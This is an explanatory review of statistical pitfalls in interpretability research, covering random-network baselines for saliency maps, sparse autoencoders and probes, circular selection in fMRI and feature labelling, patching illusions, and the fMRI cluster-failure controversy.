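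*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* replaced a model's trained weights with random ones and compared the new maps with the originals. The paper explains that the weights contain what the model has learned, so a map that does not depend on them is of no use for finding the model's faults. The tests randomised the whole network at once, then one layer after another until none of the training remained, and finally single layers with the rest intact. A separate test used models trained on images with shuffled labels. Some methods were independent of both the model and the training data. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, names guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM as two of them.

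Such maps can still look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird". A reviewer for NeurIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that the maps were only somewhat similar to detected edges and that the remaining differences might reflect the model.

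Later experiments made these findings less clear-cut. When an image contains a single object, a map that outlines the object may look right whether or not the network has learned anything. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with two objects, such as a shape and a digit, only one of which determined the correct label. The maps for trained models highlighted the object that mattered and looked clearly different from those for a random network. Both guided and plain backpropagation passed this version of the test. Whether a method fails on random weights can therefore depend on the images as well as the method.

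### Features in random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran a similar check on SAEs. They used Pythia, a family of open language models, in sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each size they trained SAEs on the activations of five versions:

- the ordinary trained model;
- a model in which every weight was random, with the same mean and variance as the trained weights;
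- a model with random weights except for its trained embeddings, the vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output;
- the model as it was before any training;
- a control, in which the trained model received a new random vector every time a token appeared, so that no word had a consistent representation.

Heap and colleagues took 100 random features from each SAE and scored them with a method called fuzzing. A language model first writes a label for each feature. It then receives passages with certain tokens marked and uses only the label to predict whether those tokens activated the feature. The score is 1 for perfect predictions and 0.5 for guessing.

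For the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs also reconstructed activations about as well for random models as for trained ones. A high average score is therefore poor evidence that an SAE has found something the model learned.

The individual features help explain the result. In a model with no trained weights, one feature in layer 20 has a label about people or entities with authority over something. Its strongest examples are "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it activates on the token "Stark" in all three. Another feature, from a model that had not begun training, responds to "trainers" whether the word means tennis coaches or running shoes. Features like these are easy to describe and recognise, which raises their fuzzing scores.

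Heap and colleagues found a measure that does separate the models. For each feature, they calculated how widely its activation is spread over different tokens:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the feature's activation that falls on token t. A feature that responds only to "Stark" has a value of 0, and one that responds equally to eight different tokens has a value of 3. In trained models the values rose from layer to layer, while in the random models they tended to stay low. Only the trained models had features that were active on many different tokens and also had accurate descriptions. Such features are better candidates for learned concepts, though Heap and colleagues caution that the measure captures abstractness only indirectly.

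Heap and colleagues suggest that random networks produce tidy features because language is already sparse, in that most words and topics are absent from any given sentence. Suppose an activation x is a mixture of a few active features z, so that x = Dz plus some noise. Multiplying x by a random matrix W turns Dz into WDz, which is a mixture of the same features in new directions, and an SAE can still separate them. In small experiments, random networks sometimes also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether this effect or the sparsity already in language matters more.

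On this account, the random network does have a direction for "Stark", and an SAE that finds it has described the network correctly. The false discovery would be to conclude that the network had learned a concept, or that the concept was authority.

Other researchers had found clearer differences between trained and random models. Bricken and colleagues reported in 2023 that similar scores separated trained single-layer transformers from random ones. Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smaller models, but it narrowed as the models grew. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues reply that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, need not be rare in the way that words are. They first called their paper *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized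 Transformers*. In the revised version, they use the narrower title about metrics and state explicitly that SAEs may capture more from trained models than from random ones.

### Random parts inside the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the language model intact and randomised part of the SAE instead. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which contains the direction that each feature stands for. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2 2B and other models with either the encoder or the decoder frozen at random values. In a "soft-frozen" version, the decoder's directions could move as long as their cosine similarity to the random starting point stayed at 0.8 or above. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)

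Their main comparison shows almost no difference between these SAEs and normal ones:

| Test | SAE with random parts | Fully trained SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of feature descriptions | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without disturbing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

The soft-frozen SAEs produced the closest matches, but they could still have learned a good deal. In a space with thousands of dimensions, any real feature is almost perpendicular to a random starting direction, so a decoder direction can keep a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point and still reach 0.6 with that feature. Fully frozen decoders did noticeably worse. In one type of SAE, they explained 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% after full training. In another type, they scored 0.57 to 0.62 on the fact-changing test, compared with 0.72 to 0.74.

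Yet when the task was to predict a concept from a single feature, an SAE with a fully frozen decoder matched the trained SAE, with both scoring 0.70. The SAEs for Gemma had 73,728 features each. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with so many features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance, which is the problem the dead salmon illustrates.

They also tested SAEs on artificial activations they built from 3,200 known features. When all the features were equally common, one popular type of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only three of the features. TopK, the type Heap and colleagues used, recovered 99.9% of the features. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the other three types recovered 7–9%, although all four explained 71% of the variance. An SAE can therefore reproduce activations fairly well without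 finding the features that generated them.

Korznikov and colleagues present all this as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs and do not reject SAEs themselves. They did not test transcoders, which the public circuit-tracing software relies on, and do not claim that the same numbers would apply to transcoders.

### Probes against a hundred random networks

In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues fed 300 film reviews into a randomly initialised copy of BERT, an older language model from Google, and looked for correlations between its activations and whether each review was positive. Many had p-values below 0.05, but the correlations were weak, and a correction for multiple tests should remove them. Researchers also use probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict some property of a text from a model's activations. If a probe does better than guessing,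 they often conclude that the model represents the property. A probe on the random network also beat guessing, and this is harder to correct for because the activations do contain some information about sentiment.

Their solution is to compare the trained model with random networks instead of with guessing. The researcher calculates a score for the trained model, such as the accuracy of a probe, then creates B random versions of the network and repeats the whole analysis on each. The p-value is

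p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

If three of 100 random networks match or beat the trained model, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. If none do, p is 1/101, or about 0.01. Adding 1 to both numbers counts the trained model itself as one of the possible outcomes, so p can never be zero. The test's false positive rate stays within the chosen threshold for any number of random networks, and with as few as 20, p can fall below 0.05.

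Méloux and colleagues applied this test to three kinds of probe, with 100 random networks each time.

**Sentiment.** For each layer of BERT, they averaged the activations over each review and trained a probe on 1,000 examples to tell positive reviews from negative ones. The probes beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer of the trained model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on the random networks. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so the average probably retains some trace of words such as "terrible". The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, but not enough to be statistically significant.

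**Parts of speech.** They trained probes on 500 sentences to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, as earlier studies had found. Only those layers did significantly better than the random networks, and by a much smaller margin than they beat a baseline that always chooses the most common category.

Gurnee and Tegmark reported in 2024 that language models represent space and time. Méloux and colleagues repeated one of the experiments on a Pythia model with 160 million parameters, training probes to predict a place's latitude and longitude from its name. They randomised the model's layers but kept its trained embeddings. Probes on the embeddings alone had an R² of about 0.45, meaning they predicted about 45% of the variation in the coordinates. After the embeddings passed through random layers, R² fell to about 0.38. Trained layers did somewhat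 better than random ones, and by the end of the model the difference was about 25 standard deviations. The random networks must all have scored nearly the same for a modest improvement to span so many standard deviations, so the difference is reliable but not necessarily large.

Researchers who use this test still need to correct for multiple tests. BERT's standard version has 12 layers, so a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value of about 0.004 for each layer, but 100 random networks cannot give one below 0.0099. For an SAE with 32,000 features, a researcher would need 640,000 random networks. Researchers can use far fewer by recording only the best score from each random network. A feature in the trained model then counts as a discovery if no more than four of 100 random networks contain any feature that scores as high. This controls the family-wise error rate because each random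 network has as many chances as the trained model to produce a high score by chance.

### What a comparison with random networks can establish

A model can fail the test and still contain the information. Méloux and colleagues say this directly about part-of-speech information, much of which a probe can read from the token embeddings and which survives a pass through random layers. The layers that failed still contained it, but their probes did no better than probes on untrained layers. A failure can also mean that the test was too weak to detect a difference, which is possible for the later sentiment layers. Failure does undermine the claim that training put the information there.

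Passing doesn't confirm the explanation either. In the place probes, random layers reduced R² from 0.45 to 0.38, so a trained model that only copied its embeddings forward would have beaten them without computing anything about geography. The embeddings themselves are a more relevant baseline for the claim that the later layers build a better map. As with the classifier that read "Texas" from the activations, a pass also doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Random weights are also a weak baseline, because almost any account that mentions something the trained network learned, even a partly wrong account, should do better on that network than on a random one.

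The result also depends on which comparison the researcher chooses. Méloux and colleagues recommend several and ask researchers to report which one they used.

| Comparison | What a higher score for the trained model suggests |
|---|---|
| The same activations with shuffled labels | The activations contain some information about the property |
| A network with only random weights | Training added the information or made it easier to read |
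| Trained embeddings with random layers | The trained layers add to the embeddings' information or preserve it better |
| One block of layers with random weights | What that block learned matters |
| A partly trained copy of the model | The later part of training matters |

Randomizing the embeddings too could easily reverse the result for places. Pythia learned the geography in its embeddings from text, so a random network that keeps those embeddings still contains that geography. If the embeddings had also been randomized, the trained model would probably have outperformed the random networks easily at every layer. A paper could accurately report either that the model learned where places are or that most of the map was there before the first layer.

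Some of these comparisons take little computation. Shuffling labels requires no new run of the model, and Méloux and colleagues note that randomising one block often takes a single extra pass. Comparisons using SAEs take more because each random network needs its own SAE. Korznikov and colleagues spent about 12 hours of processor time on every SAE they trained, and at that rate 100 random networks would take 50 days on one processor.

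Attribution graphs are harder to check against a randomised network. A randomised Gemma would not answer "Austin", so there would be no correct answer to trace and no sensible way to compare its graph with the original. A fair comparison for a circuit has to preserve the behaviour while removing the proposed mechanism. Researchers have since proposed hypothesis tests that compare a circuit with others in the same model, and "knockoff" methods that add fake features to see how often a selection procedure picks them.

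## Selecting and testing on the same data

After searching thousands of voxels or features, a researcher usually describes the few that stood out. If the description uses the same data as the search, the analysis is circular. Some of these voxels or features stood out partly by chance, so they look stronger or tidier in that data than they really are. Correcting for multiple tests excludes many false positives, but it doesn't remove the exaggeration from the results that remain. Neuroscientists argued about this problem in 2009, and some common ways of labelling features and testing directions in language models have the same weakness.

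### Correlations too high to believe

In 2003, Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned the brains of 13 people while they experienced social rejection in a game. The distress they reported afterwards correlated at 0.88 with activity in one region, the anterior cingulate cortex. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 or −1 means a perfect one. Another team reported a correlation of 0.96 between proneness to anxiety and a brain region's response to angry speech.

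Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009), in *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, argued that the measurements were too noisy to produce such figures routinely. Noise weakens a correlation according to the formula

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where reliability is how well a measure agrees with itself when researchers repeat it. Vul and colleagues estimated that personality scales seldom exceed 0.8 and fMRI measures seldom exceed 0.7. Even a perfect relationship would then give an expected correlation of only √0.56, or about 0.75 (they give 0.74).

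They collected 55 papers containing 274 significant correlations, many of them above this limit. The methods sections were too brief to explain why, so they emailed the researchers, and 53 teams answered. In 28 of the 53 studies, the team had calculated a correlation for every voxel, kept the voxels with high values, and then used the same data to report the average or highest correlation among those voxels.

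To show the problem with selecting and testing on the same data, Vul and colleagues compared the temperature on Adak Island, Alaska, with the prices of 3,315 securities over ten trading days. They kept the securities that tracked the temperature best and got an average correlation of −0.87. This is not evidence of a real relationship, because with so many securities, some were bound to match the temperature for ten days by chance.

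### Fifty correlated voxels from pure noise

The size of the effect is easy to calculate. Suppose 16 people fill in a personality questionnaire and have a brain scan with 10,000 voxels, none of which has anything to do with personality. A researcher keeps every voxel whose correlation with the questionnaire has a two-sided p-value below 0.005. The expected number is

10,000 × 0.005 = 50

The p-value comes from a test statistic t, which depends on the correlation r and the number of people n:

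t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²), so r = t / √(t² + n − 2)

With 16 people, a p-value of 0.005 corresponds to a t of 3.33, and so to a correlation of 3.33/√(3.33² + 14), or 0.66. The absolute correlations for the 50 voxels are all above 0.66 and average about 0.71, even though the true correlations are all zero.

The result looks even better if the researcher averages the activity of the voxels with positive correlations, which will be about 25 of the 50. The correlation between this average and the questionnaire scores rises to about 0.98, because averaging cancels most of the variation that doesn't follow the scores. (The rise would be smaller in a real scan, where neighbouring voxels resemble one another.) A scatter plot would show 16 points close to a straight line, with no outliers. In a second scan, the same voxels would have correlations that average zero.

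A stricter threshold makes the exaggeration worse for the voxels that pass. A Bonferroni correction for 10,000 tests would admit only correlations above about 0.89, which would usually remove every voxel in this example, as it should. But a voxel with a true correlation of 0.5 would pass only rarely, by chance, and the researcher would then report a correlation of at least 0.89.

Selection can also create apparent differences between groups. Vul and colleagues describe a study of jealousy in which activity in one brain region had a correlation of 0.88 with jealousy in men and −0.03 in women. In a second region, the correlation was 0.88 in women and −0.07 in men. The researchers had chosen the first region for its high correlation in men and the second for its high correlation in women. This raised only one correlation in each pair, so random data could have produced the same pattern.

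### How common the practice was

The problem extended well beyond studies of personality. Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues (2009), in *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, checked all 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They found at least one circular analysis in 57 (42%), and another 20 (14%) gave too little information to judge. They did not conclude that the main claims of all the papers with circular analyses were wrong, because a claim may not depend on the circular part, or the distortion may be small.

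Kriegeskorte and colleagues found both large and small distortions in their own experiments. In one experiment, people looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers used all the scans to choose voxels that differed between conditions, then trained a classifier on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the kind of object and the judgement task with over 90% accuracy, but it did equally well when they replaced the scans with random numbers. Testing on a separate half did not prevent this distortion, because they had already used that half to choose the voxels.

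When they chose voxels using only the training half of the data, accuracy on the random numbers fell to chance. In the real scans, accuracy for the task also fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75%. The circular analysis had therefore produced a false result for the task and exaggerated a real one for the kind of object.

The other experiment simulated a region that was equally active in conditions A and B and inactive in C and D. Kriegeskorte and colleagues selected voxels that were more active in A than in D, properly correcting for multiple tests, and then compared A with B in those voxels. A valid test at the 5% level should give a false positive in about 5 of 100 runs, but theirs gave one in 20 of 100. Voxels that happened to have a high signal in A were more likely to be selected, which made A look stronger than B.

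Kriegeskorte and colleagues call circularity "the error that beautifies results". It makes a figure more attractive to researchers, reviewers and editors, so papers containing it are more likely to be published, even when nobody intends to mislead.

### What the critics conceded and contested

Vul and colleagues first circulated their paper as "Voodoo Correlations in Social Neuroscience", and the researchers whose work it criticised responded quickly. Lieberman, Berkman and Wager wrote *Correlations in Social Neuroscience Aren't Voodoo* (2009). Vul and colleagues replied to them and others in *Reply to comments on "Puzzlingly high correlations"* (2009), where they wrote that all the commentators accepted that the reported correlations were too high.

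Lieberman and colleagues denied that this made the studies invalid. They argued that a researcher who tests every voxel and corrects for the number of tests has already completed the inference in one step. The correlation reported afterwards gives the same information as the p-value, and the scatter plot is meant to show that the result doesn't depend on outliers. They said the studies claimed only that a relationship existed in a certain place, not how strong it was.

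The published papers do not fit this account well. In their reply, Vul and colleagues quote a 2005 paper, co-written by Lieberman, which reported that activity in one brain region explained 74% of the variation in an ability while a questionnaire explained 16%. Only the first figure came from selected voxels, yet the paper compared the two directly and made a claim about strength by calling the brain measure a much better predictor.

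Lieberman and colleagues had a stronger case that few of the relationships were pure noise. Vul and colleagues had simulated studies with ten people, but the surveyed studies had 18 on average. High correlations are less likely to arise by chance in larger groups. Vul and colleagues answered that the studies reporting correlations of 0.8 had 12 people on average and never more than 16. But they agreed that most studies had used suitable corrections and had probably found voxels with some real relationship.

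Poldrack and Mumford (2009), in *Independence in ROI analysis*, accepted that circular selection was a problem but disputed the argument that such high correlations were implausible. They reanalysed a published dataset and found correlations above 0.8 even in a region chosen independently of the data. The reliability formula limits only the expected correlation, so a small study can exceed that limit by chance. If the expected correlation is 0.7, about 95% of studies with 16 people will find a correlation between 0.3 and 0.9. A single high correlation is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, though many of them across a literature are harder to explain.

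Vul and colleagues report that in an early version of Poldrack and Mumford's reanalysis, a circular correlation of about 0.81 fell to about 0.56 when calculated on separate data, reducing the share of variation explained from 66% to 31%. Vul and colleagues knew of no other reanalysis of this kind at the time, so nobody could say whether this much exaggeration was typical.

About a year into the argument, five participants from different sides each answered the same 14 questions in *Everything you never wanted to know about circular analysis* (Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues, 2010). They agreed on most of the practical points. They thought that slight distortions were common and severe ones less so, that circular estimates were not useful measures of an effect's size, and that inference from a circular analysis was never acceptable. They also answered "No!" when asked whether scientists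 should explore their data less. They disagreed about whether researchers should ever print a circular estimate, even with a warning.

### Labels written from the top examples

Running the same prompt through a language model twice gives essentially the same activations, without a scanner's noise. Chance differences come from the choice of prompts. In the earlier search of 32,000 SAE features for one that responds to false statements, a researcher might use 20 true statements and 20 false ones. The false statements may happen to contain more place names or longer words, and some features will separate the two groups for that reason. If the researcher picks the feature whose activation differs most between the groups and reports the difference measured on the same 40 statements, the figure will be too high, just as the voxels' correlations were.

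This problem also occurs in labelling, where it is less obvious. Researchers often print a feature's label beside a few of the passages the labeller read. Those passages make the label look accurate, but they cannot serve as a test because the labeller wrote the label to fit them. A fair test uses the label to predict the feature's activity on passages the labeller has not seen.

"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) describes how the examples that most activate a neuron can be misleading. For a given neuron in BERT, the top sentences from one collection of text often shared a clear theme, but those from another collection often shared a different one. The same happened with combinations of neurons. The paper attributes the illusion partly to the way BERT arranges sentences in its activations and partly to the text collections, each of which covers only a narrow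 range of English.

The main mistake in the BERT result was to treat a pattern in one kind of text as the neuron's meaning in all text. Circular analysis was not the main problem, because the first theme was probably not due to chance in the sample. New sentences from the first collection would probably have shown it again.

### A direction chosen because patching it works

Some researchers search for a direction in a model's activations, or a small set of directions called a subspace, that controls a particular behaviour. They use an optimisation program to look for the direction where patching has the largest effect on the output, then report that large effect as evidence that the model stores the relevant information there. In 2023, Makelov, Lange and Nanda showed that this inference can fail even when the effect is real.

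A network with three hidden units is enough to show how. Given an input x, its units and output are

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃ = x

The first unit copies the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Only the third carries information from the input to the output.

Now suppose the search finds the direction (1, 1, 0), which combines the first two units. To patch it, the researcher takes the network's activations for x and replaces their component along this direction with the one from another input, x′. This adds (x′ − x)/2 to each of the first two units:

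h = ((x + x′)/2, (x′ − x)/2, x)

output = 2 × (x′ − x)/2 + x = x′

Neither of the two units contributed to the original output, but the patch looks completely successful because the network behaves exactly as if it had received x′. The patch used the first unit, whose value nothing else in the network uses, to activate the second, which is normally inactive.

Testing on new inputs wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the patch works for every x and x′. Patching each unit separately would reveal it. Patching the first unit changes nothing, and neither does patching the second, which is zero for both inputs. Patching the third changes the output to x′.

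Makelov and colleagues reported the same effect in language models, on tasks such as identifying which of two people in a sentence receives an object. They also showed a case where the method succeeded, in which they knew where to look from earlier work on the circuit.

In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues argued that the definition of an illusion was too broad, since it also covered intuitive explanations that Makelov and colleagues would themselves accept. They also attributed the illusions in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested their directions. The first objection is serious because almost any useful direction in a large network will have some part that later layers ignore. The presence of such a part therefore doesn't prove an explanation wrong.

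The reply leaves open how often the illusion misleads people in practice, but it doesn't change the arithmetic of the small network. A large patching effect shows that a researcher can control the output through a direction, not that the model normally uses that direction. A search that rewards large effects therefore doesn't specifically select for directions the model uses.

### Attention heads on ordinary text

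An explanation can also pass a sound test and still describe only a small part of what a component does. Researchers often study attention heads, the units within an attention layer that determine how much each token draws on earlier ones, using prompts built for one task. *HeadVis* displays a head's behaviour across a broad sample of text, and Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) conclude that this behaviour rarely matches what the narrow task suggests.

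One head in Claude 3.5 Haiku was already known to help measure the length of a line of text. On ordinary text it also connects the two parts of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of long words, such as "interpret" and "ability". A description of these three behaviours would still have left out a limit that Luger and colleagues had not noticed in the examples. When they varied the year in an otherwise fixed prompt, the head responded strongly only to years from 1000 to 1986.

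Earlier work had found another head that helps the model choose the right option in multiple-choice questions. None of the head's strongest examples in ordinary text was a multiple-choice question. It seems to have the more general role of finding and copying content that the model has marked as relevant. Luger and colleagues think this is probably a single behaviour, but they had checked only a handful of examples and could not define the behaviour precisely enough to test it on the rest.

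A third head showed the clearest difference between test results and behavior on ordinary text. Luger and colleagues noticed that it seemed to pick out the odd one out. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to a country, although one was foreign. In 98% of cases, the country's name drew more on the foreign city than on any of the others. When they returned to ordinary text, the rule did not fit neatly, because some examples had nothing to do with places and others contained several places from the same region with no odd one out.

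Luger and colleagues formed their hypothesis from a few examples and tested it on sentences they wrote afterwards, so the 98% figure isn't circular. Another 185 sentences of the same form would probably give a similar result. The figure supports a claim about lists of cities, but not the claim that the head's function is to find the odd one out.

Running the test again on two kinds of new prompt helps to tell these problems apart.

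| Problem | New prompts of the same kind | A different kind of text |
|---|---|---|
| Circular selection | The effect shrinks or disappears | The effect shrinks or disappears |
| A pattern limited to one kind of text | The effect remains | The effect changes or disappears |
| A misleading patch, as in the three-unit network | The effect remains | The effect can remain |

Public tools make it easier to select a head than to test it on new data. Neuronpedia hosts a version of HeadVis with a "Head Finder" that lists the heads with the highest scores on precomputed measures. In one small model, it picks the top heads out of 192. This is a good way to find heads worth studying, but their high scores are partly a result of the selection. The open-source release of HeadVis omits the function that Luger and colleagues used to enter their own sentences, so users have to add it themselves before they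 can repeat the odd-one-out test.

### Fresh prompts and overused ones

The standard remedy for circular analysis is to choose what to test using one set of data and test it on another. Thomas Nichols, one of the five participants in the joint paper, objected that neuroscience research budgets were too limited to scan one group of people to locate an effect and another to measure it. Dividing one group's scans in half costs less, but Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agreed that a claim about people in general requires different people for each step.

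New data for testing a language model is easy to get, since a researcher can write another hundred prompts, or have a model write them, and run them in minutes. Someone who has found a feature that seems to respond to false statements can collect new statements on other subjects, check that the true and false ones are similar in length and wording, and measure the feature again. Because the new statements weren't used to choose the feature, chance patterns in the first set can't inflate the second result. However, prompts from the same template may share its quirks, so a claim about ordinary text needs to be tested on ordinary text, and a claim about language models in general needs to be tested on other models.

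A held-out set (prompts kept aside for testing) loses its value if the researcher keeps going back to it. Suppose a feature is active on half of 100 held-out prompts. A worthless explanation, which predicts the active half no better than a coin toss, should score about 50%. The table shows what happens when a researcher tests several worthless explanations on the same 100 prompts. In the second column, the researcher keeps the best-scoring explanation. In the third, the researcher reverses the predictions of any explanation that scores below 50%, then takes a majority vote of all the predictions for each prompt.

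| Explanations tried | Best single score | Score of the vote | Either one on new prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 57% | 50% |
| 20 | 59% | 64% | 50% |
| 100 | 62% | 79% | 50% |

The vote does better because it uses more information about these particular prompts. A researcher does something similar when they look at which held-out prompts an explanation got wrong, rewrite it to cover them and test it again. After enough rounds, the explanation fits the held-out set as closely as the first label fitted its top examples, because the held-out prompts were used to find it.

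Researchers can select and test on the same data without noticing. *Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* (2022), a review of one laboratory's research, describes researchers who alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months until they no longer know which came first. With a tool that draws a graph in seconds, a user could go through as many rounds in an afternoon.

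The simplest protection is to explore on one set of prompts, write down the final explanation, and only then create a new set to test it on once. If the explanation fails, researchers can add the test prompts to the exploratory set and test the next version on new ones. Researchers who want to check results as they come in can use sequential tests, which account for repeated checks. Neither method helps if many users test explanations and share only the ones that pass.

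## Errors in software that everyone shares

New data protects a researcher from patterns that arose by chance in the old data. It gives less protection from a fault in the analysis software, because the researcher will probably run the same software again. In 2016, Anders Eklund, Thomas Nichols and Hans Knutsson showed that the three most common programs for analysing brain scans relied on the same wrong assumption. Users of circuit-tracing software usually share the same few trained transcoders as well as the code.

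### How large a cluster has to be

Brain activity tends to cover several neighbouring voxels, so a correction that treats each voxel separately misses much of it. Many fMRI researchers therefore test whole clusters. *Deficient approaches to human neuroimaging* gives the reasoning: noise is less likely to push two neighbouring voxels over a threshold than one. The software works in three steps:

1. It keeps every voxel whose uncorrected p-value is below a cluster-defining threshold, usually 0.01 or 0.001.
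2. It joins neighbouring voxels that passed into clusters.
3. It calculates a size that pure noise would exceed anywhere in the brain only 5% of the time, and reports the clusters that are larger.

The salmon experiment used the first two steps, but with a fixed minimum of three voxels in place of the calculation.

The minimum size depends on how smooth the noise is, because smooth noise forms broad patches. Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson (2015), in *Can parametric statistical methods be trusted for fMRI based group studies?*, describe two assumptions behind the usual calculation. One is that the noise is equally smooth throughout the brain. The other is that the correlation between the noise in two voxels falls with the distance r between them along a Gaussian curve:

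f(r) = exp(−r² / 2b²)

where b sets the width of the curve. Real scans violate both assumptions. Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *FMRI Clustering in AFNI*, found that a curve with a longer tail usually fits well:

h(r) = a exp(−r² / 2b²) + (1 − a) exp(−r / c)

The table compares the two curves for invented but plausible values (b = 5 mm, a = 0.6, c = 12 mm).

| Distance between voxels | Gaussian curve | Curve with a long tail |
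|---|---|---|
| 5 mm | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| 10 mm | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 15 mm | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| 20 mm | less than 0.001 | 0.08 |

At a distance of 5 mm the curves almost agree, but at 15 mm the noise is about eleven times as correlated as the Gaussian curve predicts. Large clusters therefore arise by chance more often than the software calculates, so it sets the minimum cluster size too low. The problem is worse with a cluster-defining threshold of 0.01 than with 0.001, because the looser threshold produces larger clusters, which extend to distances where the curves differ.

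### Three million analyses of people at rest

Scanning people is expensive, so developers had mostly checked their methods on simulated noise. A simulation that uses the Gaussian curve cannot show that real noise doesn't follow that curve. But by 2015, researchers could download hundreds of real scans from public archives.

Eklund and colleagues took scans of healthy people at rest and analysed them as if the people had been performing a task, with invented timings such as ten seconds of activity followed by ten seconds of rest. In one version, they drew two random groups of ten people and used the software to look for differences between them. Any cluster it reported was a false positive. They repeated this 1,000 times for each combination of settings and counted the analyses with at least one significant cluster. At a family-wise error rate of 5%, about 50 analyses should have had one.

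The 2015 preprint reported almost two million analyses of 396 people. The published version, *Cluster failure* (Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson, 2016), reported three million. It covered the packages SPM, FSL and AFNI, as well as a permutation test. To compare two groups, a permutation test shuffles people between them thousands of times and records the largest cluster each time, so it needs no formula for smoothness.

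Single-voxel tests had false positive rates of 5% or less, but most of the cluster tests did not. The first row of the table uses a summary of the published results that Cox, Chen and colleagues (2017) give in *FMRI Clustering and False Positive Rates*. The other rows follow Eklund and colleagues.

| Method | Error rate at threshold 0.01 | Error rate at threshold 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard cluster tests in SPM, FSL and AFNI | mostly 20–40% | mostly 5–15% |
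| FLAME1, an option in FSL | much lower, often under 5% | often well under 5% |
| Permutation test, two groups | about 5% | about 5% |
| Fixed minimum of 80 mm³ (about ten voxels) | not given | 50–90%, except with FLAME1 |

FLAME1's error rate is lower here than it would be in many real studies, partly because there is no real effect in resting people. When Eklund and colleagues compared groups who had performed a real task, FLAME1's error rate matched that of FSL's standard method.

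The last row describes a rule of thumb that many researchers used instead of a calculation. Its error rate was 50–90%, worse than that of the standard tests that made the paper famous.

### The AFNI bug

Eklund and colleagues also found a 15-year-old bug in 3dClustSim, the AFNI program that calculates minimum cluster sizes. The program fills a grid with random numbers, smooths them to resemble the noise in a scan, rescales them to a standard variance and records how large the clusters are. At the edges of the grid, the smoothing mixed in zeros from outside, which distorted the rescaling and made the minimum sizes slightly too small. The AFNI team fixed the bug in May 2015 and labelled the change "MINOR" in the public log.

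The label was fairly accurate. Cox and colleagues, who maintain AFNI, repeated some of the analyses with the old and new versions and found that the bug had added about 3–5 percentage points to the error rate at a threshold of 0.01, and 1–2 points at 0.001. At 0.01, replacing the Gaussian curve with the long-tailed one reduced error rates by much more than fixing the bug did, though many stayed above 5%.

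The mistaken assumption about smoothness affected all three programs, but the press concentrated on the bug, which affected one. *False-Positive fMRI Hits The Mainstream* (Neuroskeptic, 2016) quotes a Wired headline, "Bug in fMRI software calls 15 years of research into question".

Cox and colleagues also objected to the paper's statement that false positives could reach 70%. That figure was the worst result in more than 3,000 sets of simulations, and it did not come from AFNI. By the same worst-case standard, the permutation test that Eklund and colleagues recommended had an error rate of up to 40%. The objection is fair, since a typical user would have had a typical error rate. But at a threshold of 0.01, that rate was still four to eight times the software's stated rate.

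### From 40,000 studies to 3,500

*Cluster failure* originally stated that its results cast doubt on the validity of "some 40,000 fMRI studies", which was roughly the number of papers in PubMed that mentioned fMRI in the title or abstract. Nichols wrote in the NISOx blog's *Errata for Cluster failure* (2016) that he regretted the number. The journal, PNAS, at first declined to print a correction because it concerned interpretation rather than fact, but later agreed. The corrected sentence refers to "a number of fMRI studies" and to "weakly significant" results.

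Nichols then estimated how many papers had used cluster tests at the threshold with the worst errors:

40,000 × 0.80 × 0.59 × 0.79 × 0.24 ≈ 3,600

From left to right, the fractions are the share of papers with original data, the share of those that corrected for multiple tests, the share of those that tested clusters, and the share of those with a threshold of 0.01 or looser. He rounded the result to 3,500 and called it a rough estimate because the fractions came from small samples of the literature. *Cluster failure revisited* (Eklund, Knutsson and Nichols, 2018) revised the estimate to about 2,500 out of 23,000 papers.

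The same calculation suggested that 13,000 papers had not corrected for multiple comparisons at all. The criticism of cluster tests did not apply to these papers because they had not used such tests, but as a group they probably contain more false positives than the 3,500.

An inflated error rate does not make every affected finding false. Eklund and colleagues suggest that a large cluster with a p-value far below 0.05 might remain significant under a better analysis, while one just under 0.05 deserves great scepticism. They could seldom tell which published findings would remain significant, because few teams had archived the data needed to repeat the analysis.

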